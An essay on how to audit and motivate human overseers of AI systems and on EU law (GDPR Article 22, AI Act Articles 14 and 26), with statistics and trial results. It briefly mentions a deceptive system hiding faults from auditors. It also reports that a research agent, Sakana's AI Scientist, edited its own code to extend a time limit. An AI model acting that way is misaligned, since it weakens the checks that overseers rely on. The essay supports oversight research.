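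The bank could learn whether the model refuses good applicants by lending to a small random sample of the people the model would refuse, and accepting any losses as the price of the information. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan showing that, without such experiments, supervisors may never learn whether a machine is better than they are.

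### Comparing the system with current practice

Even an accurate score for an AI doesn't show whether adopting it would improve anything. To find out, an organisation can randomly assign half of its new cases to the old procedure and the rest to the one that uses the AI, then compare the results. This tests the whole procedure, including how people respond to the AI's advice, and nobody has to understand how the AI works.

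Detecting a change in the rate of rare errors requires very large samples. A company needs about 3,200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.08%, it needs about 350,000 in each group.

### What a clean audit shows

Auditing a random sample takes less work. If a fraction *p* of a system's outputs is faulty, the chance that *n* random outputs are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no faults in 3,000 random outputs can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If the auditor finds one fault, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

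The rule assumes that auditors recognise every fault they see. If they notice only 60% of faults, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean cases is 0.17%. One way to measure the share of faults that auditors notice is to plant some. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that criticised everything could have scored well.

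If auditors choose a random sample after the work is finished, a deceptive system can't behave well only in the cases they will check. It could still hide faults that the auditors wouldn't recognise.

### Where audits fail

If one output in 100,000 causes a loss of $10 million, the average loss is $100 per output, yet an audit of 3,000 outputs would miss the problem 97% of the time. Showing that such losses happen less than once in 100,000 outputs would require auditing about 300,000 outputs and finding no such loss.

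An audit's result also applies only to the mix of cases sampled. Suppose a lending model makes errors on 5% of self-employed applicants and on nobody else, and 1% of applicants are self-employed. The overall error rate is 0.05%, and an audit of 3,000 cases has a 22% chance of finding no errors. If the share of self-employed applicants then grows to 20%, the error rate will be 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit that an audit with no errors seemed to establish. The bank could reduce this risk by auditing more cases from small groups. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) also recommends repeating tests on new cases from current work, because a falling score can reveal that the work has changed.

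A model is harder to score when outcomes arrive late. A bank that makes five-year loans will often have replaced its model before it knows how the loans turned out. It can instead score the model on how well it predicts missed payments in the first six months, but a model that predicts early trouble well may be worse at predicting later defaults.

### When checking is worth its cost

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how low the fault rate must be before an organisation can stop checking every output. Suppose a fault that escapes causes 600 minutes of work later, while repairing it now takes 10, so each catch saves 590 minutes. If a fault is present, a checker takes 5 minutes on average to find it. The first minute of checking a faulty output therefore saves about 590/5 = 118 minutes. That minute is worthwhile only if the fault rate is above 1/118, or 0.85%. Showing with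 95% confidence that the rate is lower takes 352 audits that find no faults.

In Lijo's model, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate until the AI is good enough to use without checking. People who know the fault rate check less as it falls, and the share of outputs that go out with a fault stays at about 0.85% in this example. People who trust the AI too much save time at first but lose more than they saved later, when someone has to deal with the extra faults.

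Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment did not involve people, who might respond differently.

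### Paying people to look for rare faults

Employees have even less reason to check for faults when they don't bear the consequences of missing them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analysed this problem in 2025 and found that motivating people to look for an AI's errors becomes more expensive as the errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Suppose checking a case costs an overseer $2 worth of effort, and the AI errs once in 100 cases. A bonus for catching a fault must reach $200 to make checking worthwhile, because the overseer can earn it only once in 100 cases. If the AI errs once in 1,000 cases, the bonus must reach $2,000.

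A company that could confirm every catch would still pay only $2 a case on average, although a large, rare bonus is a gamble for the overseer and may tempt them to invent faults. The cost is much higher if the company can see only whether the final answer is right. An overseer who checks nothing will then collect the reward in 99 cases out of 100. Checking all 100 earns only one more reward, so the company has to pay $200 for every right answer to make the effort worthwhile.

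Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a company pays a fixed amount for each right answer, then as the AI's error rate falls, the cost of motivating a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by that rate. With more complicated rewards for accuracy, the cost may grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) use a different model in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* and also find that AI makes it more expensive to motivate people to work hard.

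Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant faults by making the AI give wrong answers in a randomly chosen share of cases, and pay the overseer a bonus only for correcting these. If it plants faults in 5% of cases, a $40 bonus is enough, since 5% of $40 is $2. The required bonus doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. The overseer can't tell planted faults from real ones, so they have to look for both.

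Planting faults makes it cheaper to motivate overseers but doesn't reduce the cost of finding real faults. If the AI errs once in 100 cases, the company still spends $200 on checks per real fault, plus the cost of the time overseers spend on planted ones. If an escaped fault costs only $50, the company would do better to accept it. The company must also make sure that no planted fault reaches a customer.

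### Whether planted faults work on people

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations, in which simulated people responded rationally to the bonus. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the effect of incentives on work with AI as largely unexplored. There is better evidence on whether planted targets help people notice rare things.

People often miss targets that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images somewhat like airport X-rays missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters and added extra images with planted targets. In one experiment, this raised the share of non-planted targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a clear rise in false alarms.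 The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, rather than from the feedback after each planted one.

But when all the planted targets were of one kind, students became no better at finding the other kind. An organisation that plants only arithmetic errors in its AI's reports may therefore get overseers who are good at finding arithmetic errors but no better at finding other faults, and the most dangerous faults may be ones that nobody thought to plant.

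Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents that sometimes made hidden mistakes. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The samples are small, but an occasional reminder may not be enough.

For years, airports have planted images of weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 security officers at a European airport. Officers who found more of the planted items were more likely to find real ones that testers tried to smuggle through, so the scores measured a useful skill. The scores probably overstated that skill, however, because the planted items were easier to find than the smuggled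 ones. Buser and colleagues also warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted item.

### Deciding which cases people should see

A company can also make faults more common in the work its overseers see by choosing which cases they check. Suppose 1,000 cases contain ten faults, and eight of these are among the AI's 100 least confident answers. Checking only those 100 cases costs $200 instead of $2,000. Each real fault then costs $25 to find instead of $200, and the bonus needed for catching one falls by the same amount. The other 900 cases contain two faults, and random audits can show whether that number is growing.

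This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors. That is one reason Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier, which lowers the $2 inspection cost.

An unsure AI is not a sufficient reason to let a person decide, because the person may do no better. If a wrong decision costs *L* and using a person costs an extra *k*, a case should go to the person only if

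*L* × (AI's error rate − person's error rate) > *k*,

where both rates are for cases of that kind. The table shows four kinds of loan application, assuming that an error costs $500 and a person's time costs $10.

| Application | AI's error rate | Person's error rate | Saving from using a person, before the $10 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 6% | −$25 | AI |
| Irregular income, good records | 20% | 12% | $40 | Person |
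| Irregular income, poor records | 20% | 19% | $5 | AI |
| New type of business | 30% | 35% | −$25 | AI |

In the last two rows, the bank might do better to ask for more information before anyone decides.

Software can learn from past cases whether to assign a new one to the AI or to a person, which researchers call learning to defer. It needs cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the AI and people go wrong on each kind of case. If a bank has always given people its most difficult applications, people's error rate will look too high, so the bank should first assign some cases at random.

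The human error rate may also change once the rule is in use. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) points out that these methods usually assume that people's accuracy and effort stay fixed. In its model, a tiny difference in how well workers can check an AI may make them switch from careful checking to accepting everything. Whether people have the final say may also affect how much they learn about a case. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an employer sometimes has to weigh an AI's better-aligned choices against giving a person a reason to learn about the case.

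### Combining separate judgements

Instead of choosing between a person and an AI, an organisation can have both judge a case separately and let software combine the results. Gan and Gan describe how much this could help. They measure skill by *d*′, which is how far apart a judge's impressions of faulty and sound cases are on average, in standard deviations. If two judges' errors are independent, the best combination of their impressions has

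*d*′² = *d*′₁² + *d*′₂².

In one illustration, people with a *d*′ of 1.64 detect 50% of faults while wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases. An automated checker with a *d*′ of 2.5 detects 80% at the same false-alarm rate. Together, the people and the checker have a *d*′ of 2.99 and detect 91% at that rate.

This gain depends on each judge giving a probability or some other graded answer. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 80%, and both say only yes or no. When they disagree, the AI is more likely to be right, so the best rule is always to follow the AI, and the person adds no accuracy. If their errors are independent and equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no, they are right 97% of the time when they agree, but the AI is right only 69% of the time when they disagree. Disagreement is therefore still a useful warning, and the organisation could send those cases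 to a third judge.

People and AI systems usually share some evidence, so the gain is smaller than the formula implies. But software can estimate the overlap from past cases, while the radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities tended to count the shared evidence twice.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of assigning cases by risk is MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden. In standard screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

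Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results, the AI procedure reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

Some cancers would never have harmed anyone, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

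| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure would not raise interval cancers by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set for "much worse". The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The procedure passed because the top of that interval was below the 20% limit. ecancer reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the interval also includes no change and an increase of as much as 18%. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

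The rise in the share of cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance, although finding extra harmless cancers would also raise this figure. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89), which is more reassuring, but that difference could be due to chance. The strongest result is that radiologists did far less reading with no sign that women were worse off.

The trial tested the procedure as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from marking them. The main result was also published more than three years after the last woman enrolled, so a hospital that installs newer software will have to keep counting its own interval cancers.

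### Choosing overseers by measured skill

People also differ in skill. About a tenth of the bail judges in one large American city did better than the algorithm, so removing everyone's discretion would lose those judges' better decisions. An organisation could instead let people override a system only if their record shows they do it well.

Luck is the main obstacle to judging overseers by their outcomes. Someone tossing a coin would be right in at least 12 of 20 overrides of yes/no answers 25% of the time, so an overseer with that record may not be helping. The chance of getting at least 120 of 200 right by coin toss is about 0.3%. The overseer with the best record out of 50 will also look better than they are, so an organisation should confirm a good record on new cases before relying on it.

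Planted faults provide a record sooner, but it still takes a long time. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images an officer must see before most of the variation between officers' scores reflects real differences in skill. On average, it took 214 images for 80% of the variation to reflect skill, the minimum they recommend before a score has consequences for anyone, and 481 images for 90%. An overseer who sees 20 cases a day, 5% of them with planted faults, would need about two years to reach 481. These numbers will differ in other jobs. The scores must also include false alarms, because otherwise overseers could get perfect marks by rejecting everything.

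Scoring the reasons overseers give for overriding a model may be faster than scoring the overseers themselves. If 40 overseers each override a lending model ten times because an applicant has just changed jobs, the bank can judge that reason on 400 overrides. Overseers should record their reason before they know the outcome, so that they can't invent a better one afterwards.

A company could also cap overrides, for example at five in every 100 cases, to encourage people to save them for cases like the broken leg. But a rigid cap would be dangerous if the system broke down and gave mostly wrong answers, so an overseer who reaches the cap should be able to stop the system and ask for an investigation.

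Overseers who rarely work without AI may lose the skill that earned them their discretion. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. Other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the fall. Some professions already have rules to prevent the loss of skills. American reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass an annual test, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Overseers could face similar requirements, including regular tests without the AI.

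### Fairness and legitimacy

Overseers may reasonably object to losing authority because of a score. An overseer who gets harder cases will make more mistakes, so a fair comparison requires assigning cases randomly or giving everyone the same test cases. The score may also measure the wrong thing, as when the retailer's planners seemed to forecast badly because they were trying to avoid running out of stock. And a manager could use a badly designed test to silence an overseer who keeps finding real problems.

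Defendants can also object that if only some judges may depart from a risk score, two people with the same unusual circumstances could get different treatment depending on who hears their cases. This already happens when judges differ in skill or severity, but a formal rule would make the court responsible for it. The court could reduce the unfairness by letting any judge refer an unusual case to a colleague with a good record.

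Some people would also object to a machine deciding their case even if it made fewer errors, because they want someone to listen to them and take responsibility for the decision. A bank could offer refused applicants a hearing with a person who can correct the facts in their file, and then measure whether the resulting changes make its decisions more accurate.

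## What the law asks of human overseers

In the European Union, people who are refused a loan by software can often demand that a person hear their case. This right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A newer law, the AI Act, also requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that score borrowers and job applicants. Both laws rely on people to catch a system's mistakes, but neither specifies how well they must do it.

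### The right to a human decision

Article 22, reproduced in The DPO Centre's *Article 22*, protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

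Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, stress that the answer has far-reaching consequences. If it is a prohibition, a bank that fully automates its loan decisions without a valid exception breaks the law even if no applicant complains. The EU's Court of Justice read it as a prohibition in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It also ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

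Article 22's weak point is the word "solely". Suppose one bank lets software refuse applicants and offers a hearing to anyone who asks. Another pays a clerk to spend a minute on each case, and the clerk almost always accepts the software's recommendation. The second bank may argue that its applicants have no right to a hearing under Article 22 because a person made the decision. EU data protection authorities reject such token involvement in their guidelines. But outsiders may struggle to tell a token review from a real one, because a good overseer of a good system would also accept nearly every recommendation.

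### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. In the current text, which the European Commission publishes online, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system safely. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

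These conditions are sensible, but people can meet most of them and still judge badly. The bail judges in the large American city had full authority to override the algorithm, and an estimated 90% of them did worse than it. The "competence" requirement could solve this problem if it meant measured skill at correcting the system, but neither article provides a way to measure it.

Article 14 also mentions the risk of relying on a system too much, but not the risk of relying on it too little. The overseer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct answers lowers a system's accuracy from 95% to 93.3%. If a warning about automation bias made this person more suspicious, so that they caught 70% of errors but wrongly overturned 8% of correct answers, accuracy would fall further, to 90.9%.

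Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can describe automation bias in a manual, for example, but can't control how many scans a hospital gives each radiologist.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. The second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people.

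### Which duties apply in December 2026

Article 22 already applies, but Articles 14 and 26 do not yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain listed purposes, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

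A provider that already has a model on the market when the rules take effect can keep selling it without complying until the model's design changes significantly. A private bank could therefore install a lending model in November 2027 and use it for years without the overseers that Article 14 describes.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows an official standard, so the standards' oversight requirements may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 14. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk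 systems and dismisses the Omnibus as mostly a way to buy time.

The Omnibus also weakened an existing duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The GDPR may change as well. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

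### Whether people can do what the law asks

The best-known critique of such rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all of them were based on the assumption that people could oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggested they could not.

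Green also argues that these policies do harm even when the overseer changes nothing. A government can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say. The agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official when something goes wrong.

Green would therefore require the agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

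"Cannot" is too strong as a general rule, since some of the bail judges probably did better than the algorithm, and people improved on an AI at identifying birds. But these mixed results support Green's conclusion, because an agency can't know which kind of overseer it has without testing. A more serious objection is that only the new system has to be shown to work. If an agency can't afford a trial with thousands of cases, its officials will keep deciding without the algorithm, though nobody has asked them to prove that they decide well.

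The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions in September 2025. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed. Two of them are that systems will stay within the conditions their designers planned for and that they will hand unusual cases to a person. Three others are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

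The other seven concern people and systems together: that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that overseers have real authority, that people and machines work better together, that overseers have adequate means to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system.

In many of the report's examples, employers kept overseers from doing their job. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, but management targets rewarded the number of demands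 they sent out.

More time, training and authority might have fixed much of this, but they would be less help to an overseer who can't recognise a wrong answer. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because engineers install automatic control to do a job better than the operator can, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

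According to the report, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This is weaker evidence of poor oversight than it may appear, because an ideal overseer of a system that is right 95% of the time would follow it just as often. An auditor would need to know whether the police overrode the system in the right 5% of cases.

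AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with many steps, make oversight even harder. In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published a primer on such agents, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. They give the example of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished results might not have known to intervene.

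This is a good objection to relying on the stop button that Article 14 describes, though fieldwork can't show how often overseers miss such things. Passi and Singh want builders to make an agent's work easier to inspect, and they want deployers to secure access to records and independent reviews after a failure.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Accountability might be a good reason to want a human decision even if software made fewer mistakes. In the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture says that having somebody accountable for decisions about us is central to how people rely on one another. But holding an overseer accountable is fair only if they could have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people blamed for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs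 the force of a crash. It may be fairer to hold the manager who chose the system responsible.

Another reason is contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get it changed. This requires someone who will listen, can correct the facts and has the power to reverse the result. That person need not have made the original decision, and someone new may find it easier to acknowledge a mistake.

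The argument from dignity most directly supports having a person decide in the first place. According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, Article 22 protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". A judge who sends someone to prison can understand what prison means to that person, and may show mercy. But an official who spends one minute on a file hardly treats the applicant as more than an object. Some bail judges also seem to have detained people because a different defendant committed a violent crime the week before, which is an affront to dignity too.

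The argument for having a human decide is therefore strongest when the stakes are personal and the decision-maker engages with the case. It has almost no force when the decision is about a courier's route. For cases in between, people have to decide how many extra mistakes they will accept in exchange for a human decision, and they can do that only if someone has measured how many there are.

### Where people lower accuracy

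The law leaves room for dealing with overseers who make a system worse. Apart from its rule on biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. It requires that overseers be able to reverse any output, and that oversight suit the risk and the setting. Its aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a review that increases those risks arguably defeats its purpose. However, an overseer who makes a system less accurate may still reduce risk by preventing the most harmful errors.

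Article 22 likewise allows software to make the first decision when an exception applies, with a person available afterwards. Suppose a bank's software handles 10,000 applications and gets 500 wrong. If the overseer in the earlier example reviewed all of them, errors would rise to 675. Suppose instead that the software decides and 300 refused applicants ask for a hearing, 120 of whom deserved a loan. With the same skill, the overseer would correct 72 refusals and wrongly reverse 9, leaving 437 errors.

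This works because wrong decisions are much more common among decisions that reach a hearing than among decisions in general. That might not be true if the people who complain are mainly those with the most time or confidence. Hearings also don't catch loans the bank should have refused, since nobody contests those.

### Audits, tests and certificates

Reviewing single cases is only one of the forms of oversight that EU law contains.

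| Form of oversight | Where the law has it | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides, or reviews on request | GDPR, Article 22 | No standard for the person's accuracy |
| A person can override or stop the system | AI Act, Article 14 | No duty to measure whether overrides help |
| Tests of the system | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | The system may do well in tests but worse with its overseers |
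| Certification before sale | AI Act, conformity assessment | Providers of lending and hiring systems assess themselves |
| Monitoring during use | AI Act, Articles 26 and 72 | Deployers may delete logs after six months in some cases |
| Independent audits | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Covers only the largest online platforms and search engines |

The AI Act treats human oversight partly as a backstop. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the Act's statement that oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the other requirements, such as those on data, record keeping and accuracy. For lending and hiring systems, none of these requirements will have practical effect before December 2027.

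In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose combining several layers of oversight. One person might correct individual outputs, while developers watch for a decline over many cases and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, which an organisation can measure.

Regulators could instead settle for paperwork, a temptation that Johann Laux, who co-wrote that framework and the paper on automation bias, describes in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast. A company could hand an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box to say it had instructed them. To find out whether the instructions worked, it would have to test the overseer afterwards, which is slower and more expensive.

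Monitoring also needs records that last long enough. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. A bank that kept them for only six months could not compare its predictions for five-year loans with how the loans turned out.

Audits can't replace an individual's right to challenge a decision, because they usually find a mistake after it has done harm. The EDPS also warns that people whose cases are not in the sample may get no remedy. An audit might show that a lending model wrongly refuses 5% of self-employed applicants, but a baker among them would still need someone at the bank with the power to reopen the case.
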